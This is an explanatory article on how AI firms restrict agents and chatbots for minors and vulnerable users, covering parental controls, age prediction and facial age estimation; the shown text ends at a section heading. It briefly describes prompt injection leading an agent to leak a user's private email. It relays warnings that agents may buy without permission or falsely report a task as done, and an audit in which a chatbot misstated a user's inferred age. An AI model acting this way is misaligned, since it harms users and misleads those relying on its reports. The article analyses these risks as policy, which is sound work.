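# Restricting AI agents for particular groups of users

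## What does it mean to restrict an AI agent for some users only?

Some AI companies now limit what their systems may do for particular groups of users, chiefly minors, while leaving the same functions on for everyone else. For example, an adult in the United States can ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to find a restaurant for four on Friday and book the table. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* describes an agent mode called Tasks, which can carry out a job of several steps from start to finish and use linked services such as the booking site OpenTable. Tasks is only for users aged 18 and over, as is auto browse, the function that lets Gemini operate websites in the Chrome browser. Google opens the Gemini app to people over 13 (older in some countries), so a sixteen-year-old who makes the same request can get restaurant recommendations but has to book the table without Gemini's help.

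An AI agent is an AI system that answers a user and also takes actions for them, such as browsing, buying or moving money. The same product can be an agent for some users and a chatbot for others, as Gemini is for the adult and the sixteen-year-old in the example. A targeted restriction turns off or limits an AI function for an identified group of users while others keep it. A universal restriction puts the same limit on every user. Google applies both kinds to auto browse. Nobody under 18 can use it, and adults may have to take over from Gemini to complete a payment.

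A restriction can block an agent entirely or only lower its autonomy level, meaning how far it may act alone. The agent may be allowed only to recommend, to act after the user approves, or to act freely within preset limits such as a spending cap. For example, a service could let an agent compare loans for a customer in debt but not apply for one.

### Why acting adds risk

A wrong answer about money usually does harm only once somebody acts on it, and before then the person may doubt it or ask a relative. An agent can act before the person has that chance. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the agent may click the wrong button, order the wrong quantity, complete a purchase without permission or report a task as finished when it is not. It can reach every site where the user is already signed in, and it may pass personal information to the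 sites it visits. A website or email can also contain hidden instructions that trick the agent, an attack called prompt injection, which might make it copy private details from the user's email and post them in public. Google makes the user responsible for whatever the agent does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

Agents that run on a schedule add a further problem. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* covers one such agent and warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

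AI agents usually protect users by asking for confirmation. Gemini is meant to ask before it sends a message, submits a form or buys something, and Google describes the user's own monitoring as the most important safeguard. This is sensible advice for most adults, but it assumes the user reads the request, understands it and is in a state to refuse. The case for targeted restrictions begins with users who may not be able to do this. For example, a person in a manic episode may enthusiastically approve every purchase, and a person with dementia may not remember starting the task.

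An agent can do its job correctly and still cause harm. In *Combodied Agents*, which proposes agents built around the condition of the person they serve, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an older adult who misses a dose of medication. A software agent can send another reminder, and a robot can fetch the pills, but neither action reveals whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided to refuse the drug. Each case calls for a different response. Ding and colleagues conclude that how much the agent does should depend on the person's state and competence as well as the risk. Users may be able to delegate routine, reversible tasks almost completely, while decisions about health may need an explanation, explicit consent or a human being. The paper argues for a design and does not test a working system. One drawback of the design is that the agent has to keep watching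 the user to know their condition.

Conversation carries risks, and many restrictions on minors address only these, such as sexual or violent roleplay and content about extreme dieting. An agent's ability to act adds further risks.

### What makes a person vulnerable

People are vulnerable when their personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. How long those circumstances last matters a lot when designing a restriction.

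Age is a fixed status because on any given day a person either is or is not under 18. A document can prove it, and the date it ends is known years ahead. Dementia is a lasting condition that tends to get worse, but it affects people to different degrees and can vary from day to day, so a bank can learn little from a diagnosis alone about whether a customer can manage a particular payment. Grief, debt and an acute mental health crisis are passing states. Someone can enter one overnight without anything changing on their account, and a restriction that made sense in March may be insulting by September.

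The standard definition of a vulnerable customer in British finance comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms. The FCA's 2021 *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* defines one as someone whose personal circumstances put them at unusual risk of harm, above all when the firm they deal with lacks "appropriate levels of care". The Consumer Duty, the FCA's later rule on outcomes for retail customers, uses the same idea. The FCA groups the causes of vulnerability into health, capability, resilience and life events. *Vulnerability characteristics and drivers*, advice from CPAG, a British charity that campaigns against child poverty, gives bereavement, job loss and the end of a relationship as examples of life events. Low resilience means being less able to withstand a financial or emotional shock, and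 low capability includes knowing little about money or lacking confidence in handling it.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the FCA's definition "very broad indeed" and reads the four headings as placing a person somewhere on a spectrum of risk. Ellis's *FCA sets out fresh best practice guidance for vulnerable customers* reported in 2020 that almost half of UK adults in a survey, 24.1 million people, showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability. No company could sensibly turn off an agent for half the adult population, so a characteristic from this list cannot by itself trigger a restriction. The FCA also wrote the list for a different purpose. It wants vulnerable consumers to get "outcomes as good as those for other consumers", which requires more care and may well mean more service.

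The words about the firm's level of care also make vulnerability depend partly on the setting and on how the firm behaves, so the same person can be vulnerable in one place and not in another. A widow who has just received a life insurance payout may be safe asking an agent to book trains or sort her email, but at serious risk if the same agent can invest the money on a single late-night instruction. A man whose first language is not English may struggle with a credit agreement that a salesperson reads out over the telephone, but have no trouble with an assistant that explains it in his own language. A gambler in debt needs protection from an agent that holds a payment card far more than from one that gives advice about back pain. "Vulnerable user" is therefore a poor label for a whole account, and a restriction makes more sense when it limits a particular function for people in a particular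 circumstance.

### Three ways into a restricted group

A service has to identify a group's members before it can restrict them. It can get this information from the user or somebody else, or infer it.

The simplest method is to ask users. A teenager who gives a true date of birth at sign-up is placed in the group for minors. Adults can also opt in to protections. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that an adult may turn on a setting that reduces sensitive content, or name a trusted contact to be told when the service detects signs of danger. Self-report is the least intrusive method, but it fails with users who have a reason to lie, such as a fifteen-year-old who wants the adult version, and with those who do not recognise the state they are in.

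In the second case, somebody else reports that the user is vulnerable. For a child, this is normally a parent. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains how a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager can turn off individual functions. Two of these belong to ChatGPT Work, which Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* calls OpenAI's productivity agent. The parent can stop the agent from visiting public websites with its built-in browser, and can stop code that it runs from connecting to online services. Both functions are on unless the parent turns them off, whereas Google doesn't offer auto browse to minors at all. The parent and the teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and either can end the link, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

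For an adult, the report might come from a carer, a clinician or a bank that has noticed strange payments. Acting on it is a more serious step than acting on a parent's report about a child, because most adults have given nobody comparable authority over themselves. The person reporting may also have a motive. For example, a relative who says that an elderly man can no longer manage his money may stand to gain from controlling it.

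In the remaining method, the system infers membership from what it observes, so nobody has to report it. The best-known example is age prediction, which estimates from account data and behaviour whether a user is under a given age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a procedure that can classify an account as a minor's even when the user has already given a date of birth. Inference can identify people whom no one has reported and who would never report themselves, but it also misclassifies people who did nothing to cause the error.

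These sources of information can contradict each other, so a service has to rank them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the age given on the account, a verified age or a predicted age can each put a user into the version for under-18s. A prediction can override the date of birth the user entered. A check by an outside company, using a live selfie or an identity document, can override the prediction, and OpenAI then stops predicting that account's age. These methods are all forms of age assurance, which means establishing a user's age by self-declaration, estimation or verification. Most vulnerabilities other than age cannot be verified this way, since no document shows, for example, that someone is not in crisis.

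### Limits that serve other purposes

Many other rules give some users less than others, such as employers' rules on what software their staff may use. According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, an administrator must enable the assistant for adults on work or school accounts, and a parent can turn it off for a supervised child through Family Link, Google's parental supervision service. Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, written for administrators, also lists policies for allowing or blocking auto browse at particular web addresses, although Google does not yet offer auto browse to managed users. An employee and a child may lack the same feature, but the employer is mainly concerned with the organisation's data and systems, while the parent is mainly concerned with the child.

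A targeted restriction of the kind at issue here is meant to protect the restricted user, even if the company also hopes to avoid a lawsuit. Limits on suspected wrongdoers protect third parties instead. OpenAI, for example, may end a conversation, suspend an account or close it permanently over concerns about violence towards others. This can overlap with protections for teenagers, since a parent with a linked account may receive a notice when OpenAI suspends a teenager's account for this reason. Other limits depend on price or geography. Google has set a daily limit of 20 auto browse requests for subscribers to one paid plan and 200 for subscribers to a more expensive one, regardless of how vulnerable they are.

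### The vocabulary of sorting errors

Any method of sorting users will put some of them in the wrong group, and four terms describe how often.

- The base rate is the share of all users who belong to the group that the service is looking for.
- A false positive is a user whom the service restricts although that user is not in the group.
- A false negative is a user in the group whom the system misses.
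- Precision is the share of flagged users who really belong to the group.

In a hypothetical service with 1,000 users, 100 are minors, a base rate of 10%. The system flags 150 accounts, of which 80 belong to minors and 70 to adults. That makes 70 false positives and 20 false negatives, and the precision is 80 out of 150, or 53%. If the same system, with the same error rates, is used on a service where only 10 in 1,000 users are minors, it catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 77 adults, so precision drops to roughly 9%. Precision falls because minors are rarer, so most of the flagged accounts belong to adults. The same problem affects any attempt to detect an uncommon state, such as a suicidal crisis.

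### From terms of service to automatic sorting

The oldest form of targeted restriction in consumer AI is a minimum age in the terms of use, a rule that either allows or denies access. In 2024, Google required users of the Gemini web app to meet a minimum age and blocked accounts that parents managed through Family Link.

OpenAI took a different course over the following two years. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published that September, announced that the company would sort accounts by estimated age and give minors a version of ChatGPT with its own policies. When the system was unsure, it would treat the user as under 18 and let adults prove otherwise, accepting that more adults would be treated as minors so that fewer minors would be treated as adults. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month. In December, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its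 written rules for how its models should behave, as described in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

By then the sorting had begun to reach some consumer accounts, and in January 2026 OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the rollout. False positives soon followed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version who considered the process for leaving it an invasion of their privacy. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI named the restricted version ChatGPT for Teens and added a set of learning tools. As OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains, anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, goes into this version automatically. OpenAI continues to update its predictions after sign-up, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for some time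 may receive an email and a prompt to verify their age because their account has been moved.

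## What do AI companies switch off, and for whom?

AI companies can restrict a user mildly, by changing what the system will say, or strictly, by shutting that user out. In between, they can remove a feature such as memory, make an agent wait for approval, limit the hours of use or alert another person. ChatGPT for Teens includes almost all of these restrictions. OpenAI applies the milder ones automatically and leaves most of the stricter ones to parents.

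### Limits on what the system says

ChatGPT for Teens limits some content by default for all its users, on both free and paid personal plans. OpenAI lists graphic violence; viral challenges that could encourage dangerous behaviour; sexual, romantic or violent roleplay; and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. The limits reduce teenagers' exposure to this content while leaving the rest of ChatGPT available. They also affect some harmless requests. For example, a sixteen-year-old writing a story about the Somme may get a less graphic battle scene than the account in her history textbook, though the loss is fairly small because she can still consult that account.

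OpenAI also shows no advertisements to teenagers, though according to its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adults may see them on the free plan and on Go, a paid plan. This is the one restriction where the teenager loses nothing and the company bears the whole loss.

A content filter sorts by topic, so it can miss harm that comes from the relationship between the user and the chatbot. For example, a message telling a lonely fourteen-year-old that the chatbot missed her today contains no forbidden subject. OpenAI has therefore extended its rules for teenagers beyond roleplay. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Teenagers also see reminders to take breaks and regular cues that they are talking to an AI. OpenAI hopes these measures will push them towards people they know. This is reasonable, but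 a teenager with nobody to turn to may lose a source of comfort without finding another.

The mildest restriction applies to homework. When a student seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT suggests Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and works through the problem in steps. Engadget points out that the student can ignore the suggestion. The teenage version can also make ordinary mistakes. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, found that an interactive diagram of the ideal gas law in one of OpenAI's example posts showed the concept incorrectly.

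### Features that parents can remove

A parent who links accounts with a teenager can manage eleven settings. OpenAI leaves eight of them on by default:

- the sensitive-content filter
- the use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models
- memory, which starts off in some regions
- Health, which connects medical and fitness data where it is available
- voice
- image generation
- the agent's web browser
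- network access for code that the agent runs

The other three are off by default. Study Mode can open automatically in every new conversation or only during set study hours. Quiet hours block ChatGPT altogether.

With these defaults, ChatGPT for Teens removes few features by itself. OpenAI mentions "some feature limits" for accounts it classes as under 18, but a teenager whose parents never link an account generally keeps memory, voice and images. Parents can also loosen the protections. For example, they may be able to turn off the sensitive-content filter for a mature seventeen-year-old while the other teenage safeguards stay in place.

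Memory is the feature with the best argument for removal. Josh Golin, who directs Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, told Engadget that memory is among the ChatGPT features that do most to create attachment. A chatbot that retains less about a user has less to build a relationship with. Engadget advises parents to turn memory off and mentions research from Drexel University that appears to support Golin. But without memory, a student has to explain again in each conversation that she has dyslexia, or which exam she is revising for.

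Whether to turn off voice and image generation is harder to judge. Turning off voice makes ChatGPT seem less like a companion, but it may also shut out teenagers who find typing or reading difficult, and Engadget recommends leaving voice on for accessibility. Turning off image generation prevents a teenager from using ChatGPT to make a humiliating picture of a classmate, but also from using it to make a diagram for a biology project.

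A company can withhold a function without banning a subject, as OpenAI does with its Health setting. Eligible teenagers in the United States can connect Apple Health and supported medical records. If a parent turns the feature off, OpenAI disconnects it and deletes the synced data, but the teenager can still ask general questions about health. Parents cannot see the connected data or the conversations about it, whether the feature is on or off.

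All these settings stop applying if the teenager unlinks the accounts, so the stricter parts of ChatGPT for Teens depend on the teenager's cooperation or on parental authority outside the software.

### Agent functions for minors

Companies' restrictions differ more for agents than for content. Google limits Tasks and auto browse to adults, while OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT Work and leaves parents to turn off the parts they dislike.

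The main part is the cloud browser, which operates websites from a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives examples such as finding an item in a nearby shop and asking businesses for quotes through their public forms. OpenAI does not offer the browser on the free or Go plans, so many teenagers will not have it. The agent should ask for confirmation before doing anything that is hard to undo or creates a financial or legal commitment.

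At launch the browser could not sign in to websites or make payments. OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, now says it works on websites where the user signs in, but OpenAI's description of the parental switch still refers only to public websites. An agent's mistakes can matter much more once it is signed in, because it can then change an order or send a message in the user's name, rather than just waste time searching a shop's public pages.

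Turning off network access prevents code that the agent runs from sending private data elsewhere, but it also prevents that code from downloading live weather readings for a student's science project. The setting does not affect search, plugins, connected apps or the cloud browser. OpenAI lists no single switch for the whole agent, so a parent who wants to block it completely has to schedule quiet hours, which also block ordinary ChatGPT.

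OpenAI is stricter about payments. On 13 November 2026 it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay by card. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the wallet is only for Americans aged 18 and over who subscribe to the Pro plan and have an eligible card. In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls with a simulated teenage account and found problems with purchases inside the chat, among other things, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). The test came before both ChatGPT for Teens and the wallet, so it doesn't show how well the current controls work.

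Anthropic requires users of its Claude apps to be at least 18, so it has no teenage version with separate switches for browsing, coding or connected accounts. It lets other companies build products for minors on its models if they add their own safeguards.

Adults also face limits on what agents can do autonomously, but these apply to every user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, whoever the buyer is. OpenAI's dots are personal assistants that take on continuing responsibilities and look for ways to help before the user asks. They too seek approval for some actions. In an example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide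 on 2 December 2026.

The universal check may not last. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to let the agent handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The check now gives vulnerable adults some protection without anyone having to identify them. If OpenAI makes it optional, the people most likely to waive it may include those who need it most.

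### One purchase under four settings

An invented example shows how much the autonomy level matters. A man already in debt tells an agent, "buy this £600 phone on credit". The lender charges 29.9% a year over two years, so he would pay about £32.46 a month, or £779 in total.

With full autonomy, the agent chooses the lender, fills in the application from saved details and accepts the agreement, so one sentence from the man commits him to two years of debt. A preset limit would help only if it applied to the right amount. Fortune (2026) reports that PayBox, a wallet that agents in Claude and ChatGPT can use, lets users restrict it to purchases under $100 or require a notification before each one. A £100 cap on the price would block the phone, but a £100 cap on each payment would allow the £32.46 instalments. Someone in debt needs a limit on the total amount owed, or a ban on credit.

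If the agent needs approval, it prepares the application and stops so that the man can see the lender, the monthly payment and the £779 total before he confirms. ChatGPT Wallet handles card purchases similarly. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The scan is good evidence that the cardholder is present, but it doesn't show whether he can afford the phone. If the main danger is that he buys on impulse, a day's delay before the agent submits the application would probably protect him better than a second confirmation.

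An agent that is only allowed to make recommendations compares phones and loans, points out that this loan adds £179 to the price, and leaves the application to him. He can still apply, but he has to enter his income and complete the lender's form himself, which takes effort and gives him time to reconsider. But someone whose disability makes forms difficult uses an agent so that they don't have to fill in the form themselves.

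At the strictest setting, the agent refuses to arrange credit and refers the user to a person, perhaps a free debt adviser or, in a bank's own app, a member of staff. This keeps the agent from adding to his debts. But if his only phone has broken and he needs one for work, a flat refusal leaves him still needing a phone, with less help finding one. The agent could decline the loan and still look for a £120 refurbished phone that he can pay for now. Refusing only the loan restricts him much less than removing the whole shopping function.

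### Time limits

Quiet hours are the strictest setting a parent has in ChatGPT. The parent can schedule several blocks of time during which the teenager cannot use ChatGPT or its agent. This protects sleep and family meals, but it blocks useful activity as well as harmful activity. For example, a teenager who is distressed at two in the morning cannot use ChatGPT, which might have offered a helpline number.

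Google seems to be working on a daily allowance instead. Oberoi (2026), in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats*, found signs of a lockout screen that would tell children when they could use Gemini again. Until Google releases something like this, parents who supervise a child's account can only allow Gemini or block it. An allowance limits total use better than a schedule does, but it can run out when a child is halfway through an essay, and it doesn't stop them from using it all after midnight.

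### Alerts to another person

An alert leaves the user's functions alone and takes away some privacy instead. In ChatGPT, linking a teenager's account turns on safety notifications by default. OpenAI may notify the parent in three situations:

- Trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm.
- Reviewers identify behaviour that may point to disordered eating. OpenAI added this alert with ChatGPT for Teens, and it covers ordinary chat but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, the coding tool.
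- OpenAI deactivates the account over conversations about violence.

Parents cannot read the teenager's conversations or follow activity as it happens. A notification briefly describes the concern, gives details of any deactivation and, where available, links to support. It never includes a transcript, and OpenAI's support staff will not supply one. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent hears about it, and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. An hour is quick for a human review but may be too slow in an emergency. OpenAI also warns that the system may miss some concerns.

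Google filters what Gemini tells minors, but as of early November 2026 it could not report a child's chats to parents. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) describes unreleased text in Google's Android app for an alert that would do this. The text would tell the child in advance that a parent will hear about chats related to self-harm. Schenck suspects that the warning could stop teenagers from raising the subject, leaving parents knowing even less. I still would not want Google to hide the alert from the child, because a secret one would destroy trust the first time it went off.

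Alerts also rely on the parent to help. A teenager distressed by a parent's violence may be in more danger after the alert arrives. OpenAI sends only a brief description, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Shutting a group out

Character.AI, where people talk to AI characters, many of them created by other users, went further than any parental setting. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually to zero. Under-18s could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

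This restriction removed open-ended chat, the function that carried the risk, and left the rest of Character.AI in place. A teenager could no longer spend months in private conversation with a character who seemed to love him, which content filters alone had not reliably prevented. But open-ended chat was the main reason to use the product, and some teenagers lost a character they had talked to every day. The gradual reduction at least gave them a few weeks to prepare.

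In October 2025, Meta announced controls that would let parents block their teenagers' private chats with AI characters on its apps. In January 2026, before those controls were ready, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters, starting in the coming weeks and lasting until it had built a new version. The change applied to people who had given a teenager's date of birth and to people whom Meta, using its own system, suspected of being under 18. Teenagers kept access to Meta AI, the company's general assistant, with age-appropriate protections.

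Anthropic's minimum age is broader than the restrictions at Character.AI and Meta, which match the danger more closely. It excludes minors from the entire Claude app, including functions that pose little risk. This prevents every harm that a minor could suffer while using Claude, but it also means that a seventeen-year-old who only wants help with calculus can't use it.

### What adults can choose for themselves

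Adults get far fewer protections than teenagers and have to opt in to most of them. When a ChatGPT user turns 18, OpenAI gives about a week's notice and then turns the teenage protections off by default. The user can turn the sensitive-content filter back on, but this does not restore everything in the teenage version. They can also agree to link accounts with a parent again.

The other main option is Trusted Contact. The person the adult names must agree to the role, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Unlike a linked parent, the contact cannot control settings. The feature is also narrower than the parental alerts. If a young woman with an eating disorder turns 18, her mother stops receiving the teenage notifications that day, and OpenAI's description of Trusted Contact covers suicide but does not mention eating disorders.

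Letting adults opt in to restrictions respects their right to decide, and it works well for people who can anticipate problems. A man with bipolar disorder might name his sister as a trusted contact and put a $100 limit on his agent's wallet while he is well. During a manic episode, however, he may raise the limit. A setting that took a few days to undo would be more useful, because his earlier decision would still protect him when his judgement had changed.

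People who do not recognise that they are vulnerable benefit little from these measures. A teenager receives the content limits and the rules on emotional language without opening the settings menu, but a widow with early dementia who never opens it gets the ordinary adult version, including any agent functions that come with her subscription.

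## How does a service work out that a user is a minor?

A service can ask users how old they are, estimate their age from their behaviour, conversations or face, or check proof such as a passport. Proof is the hardest to fake, but it requires the most personal information. OpenAI therefore starts by asking, adds an estimate, and uses proof mostly for adults who want to correct a mistake about their age.

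### Asking for a date of birth

With self-declaration, the service asks the user to enter a date of birth, or just tick a box, and stores the answer itself. Users can get through with a false age with no effort. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) describes lying about age as common among children online.

Users who misstate their age are mostly minors claiming to be adults, since few adults would claim to be fourteen and lose features they pay for. A stated age under 18 is therefore much better evidence than a stated age over 18. OpenAI's rules accept a stated teenage age but treat a stated adult age as only one signal among several.

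ChatGPT used to rely on the birthday a user typed at sign-up. FOX 2 Detroit's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reported that the sign-up process did not verify it. A watchdog group using fake teenage accounts openly mentioned the supposed users' ages in conversation, and ChatGPT answered anyway.

### Predicting age from an account

Age prediction uses information the company already holds, so the user doesn't have to submit anything. OpenAI says the signals it uses include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. Its current help page also lists the general topics the user talks about. OpenAI gives users the teenage version if the system identifies them as teenagers, and they don't have to do anything, not even open a new account. Users whose age is in doubt also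 get the teenage version.

OpenAI doesn't explain how much each signal counts, and each is weak evidence by itself. A maths teacher who asks about quadratic equations every weekday at four o'clock may look like a pupil, and a teenager who uses ChatGPT to run a small online shop may look like an adult. Combining signals helps, and so does observing an account for longer, because a two-day-old account has almost no pattern to study.

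Each time the system updates its prediction of a user's age, it may find a teenager it missed before, but it may also misclassify an adult. An adult who doesn't want this analysis may have to submit a selfie or an identity document to end it. Some accounts can't use this verification process. OpenAI also accepts objections by email.

Faking an age is harder with age prediction than with a form, because the user would have to behave like an adult for as long as the predictions continue. How much harder depends on the error rate, which OpenAI does not give in its January announcement or its help page. The help page says only that age prediction is "not perfect".

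### The reported 12% error

The commonly cited error rate for OpenAI's age-classification system comes from a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report on the company's plan to allow erotic conversations for adults. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system had at times classed minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same percentage but omits "at times", which makes the rate sound fixed.

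Multiplying the two numbers gives 12 million misclassified minors a week, but fewer teenagers than that probably end up in the adult version, because those who give their true age go into the teenage version whatever the model predicts. The 12% could also be too low for the users who matter most, teenagers who claim to be adults. If OpenAI measured it across all minors, including those who gave their true age, the error rate for this group would be higher, because the stated age is one of the signals the model uses.

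The 12% figure covers only false negatives, the minors the system failed to flag. OpenAI could reduce them by flagging more accounts, but that would restrict more adults, so the 12% alone doesn't show how accurate the system is. The figure also dates from when the system was new, and OpenAI has since had most of a year to adjust the system. No later error rate has replaced it. The best evidence on the current system comes from outside testers, who can tell whether it caught their own accounts but not how often it is wrong overall.

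### Estimating age from conversation

Unlike most websites, a chatbot receives pages of the user's own writing. Figueira and colleagues tested whether chatbots could estimate age from that writing alone, and whether they would act on the estimate. The researchers ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. All five companies' policies barred children under 13, except that Google allowed them to use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts.

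The team wrote prompts for imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, plus a teenager and an adult, and matched the children's spelling to their age. Some prompts stated the age or school year, while others hinted at it with a sum from second-grade maths or a question about a children's television show. After each prompt, the team asked the chatbot how old it thought the user was. They ended every session by asking for a poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot was still answering.

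When the child's age was explicit, the chatbots placed the user under 13 in 93% of single-prompt tests and 99% of longer conversations. But when given hints, they made a correct estimate only 19% of the time after one hint and 42% after six in the same conversation.

These averages combine very different results for different ages. After six hints, the chatbots correctly identified 10 of 15 imaginary five-year-olds, but only 1 of 15 eleven-year-olds. The five-year-olds' spelling revealed their age, whereas an eleven-year-old's question about a science project could easily come from a teenager. The children nearest the age limit were the hardest to identify, and they are also more likely than five-year-olds to use a chatbot alone.

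No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 experiments with child users. In two, the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around but didn't mention permission to use the service. In another, ChatGPT worked out from a 2020 birth date that the user was five, then said it was joking and gave the user's age as sixteen.

Figueira and colleagues suggest that the companies may be practising "willful ignorance". They note that Gemini and Meta AI often answered the imaginary children in childish language, and that chatbots were more willing to guess the ages of older users. The companies may also have a legal motive, since American duties over children's data can depend on whether a company actually knows that a user is under 13. But the tests cannot establish intent. A chatbot trained to avoid guessing personal characteristics, or one that assumed most of its users were adults, might behave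 in much the same way.

Models are able to act when they detect a child, and the 42% is far from the limit of what the technology can do. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 model written instructions to keep estimating the user's age, and to end the chat and refer the child to a parent once it was confident the user was under 13. It identified the child in 59 of 60 tests where the age was explicit. After a single hint, it ended the chat in only 6 of 72 tests, all with imaginary five-year-olds. In the longer conversations, it used hints alone to stop every child before the fourth age check.

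Identifying minors would be harder for a real service. The researchers invented the children's messages, and they warn that twelve- and thirteen-year-olds may be difficult to tell apart. The audit also used chatbots without logging in, so it did not test the account-based age prediction that OpenAI began rolling out in January 2026.

### Whether practice has changed

OpenAI now has both age prediction and a version for teenagers, but in October 2026 an outside test found a similar gap on logged-in accounts.

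*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute registered accounts as adults and then wrote like young teenagers. Over a week they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenage version. The testers then said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT told one of them, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

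The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the same result. It gives no rate to compare with the 12%, because the testers were looking for a failure and did not sample ordinary teenagers. They may also have used their accounts at times or in ways that led the model to classify them as adults. A system that relies on patterns has little to analyze after only a week, but that is still a long time for a thirteen-year-old to go without the protections.

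The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when in doubt. Either the system rated these users as very likely to be adults, despite what they wrote, or the policy covers fewer cases than its wording suggests. The most likely explanation is that the part of ChatGPT that writes replies works separately from the part that classifies accounts, so a statement in a chat may have little effect on the classification.

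OpenAI has reason to be cautious about acting on a single sentence, because "I am 13" might come from a novelist writing dialogue or a mother who has pasted in her son's message. Repeated statements over several days are much stronger evidence. A service could apply the teenage content limits to the current conversation straight away and ask the user to confirm their age before it reclassifies the account, so an adult mistaken for a minor would lose very little.

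OpenAI's terms bar children under 13, but its age prediction sorts users into under-18s and adults. Its help page does not explain what happens when the system finds a child that young.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation software estimates a person's age in years from a photograph, usually a live selfie. It compares features of the face with patterns learned from photographs of people of known age. The software doesn't need to identify the person, and a service can discard the image once it has the estimate.

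The main public tests of algorithms that estimate age from a face come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested companies' algorithms on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. By August 2025 the results covered 33 algorithms. On immigration office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst.

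Image quality also affects accuracy. One algorithm from Yoti, a British age-assurance company, had an average error of 2.4 years on mugshots and 4.3 years on border photographs. NIST describes the border photographs as webcam images that often have poor lighting or a head turned to one side, so they are the closest of the four sets to a selfie a teenager would take at home.

An error of two or three years matters little when the user is 40, but it makes a strict cut-off at 18 unreliable. Many services could add a safety margin, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. Under this "Challenge-25" rule, the software passes people it estimates to be 25 or older, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. For five of the algorithms, the table gives the share of people at each true age who would pass, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

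| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Regula 000 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Yoti 003 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Viante 000 | 9.1% | 26.0% | 37.3% | 45.2% | 69.0% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu 001 | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

Minors who pass are false negatives for a service trying to detect minors, but NIST calls them false positives because its test looks for adults. The best algorithm in the table lets through about 2% of seventeen-year-olds, but roughly 90% of twenty-year-olds have to provide further proof. Raising the threshold to 28 lets through only 0.7% of seventeen-year-olds, but about 97% of twenty-year-olds then need further proof. Protecting minors this way mostly burdens young adults. The choice of supplier matters even more than the threshold, since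 the worst algorithm lets through more than half of seventeen-year-olds.

### Differences between groups

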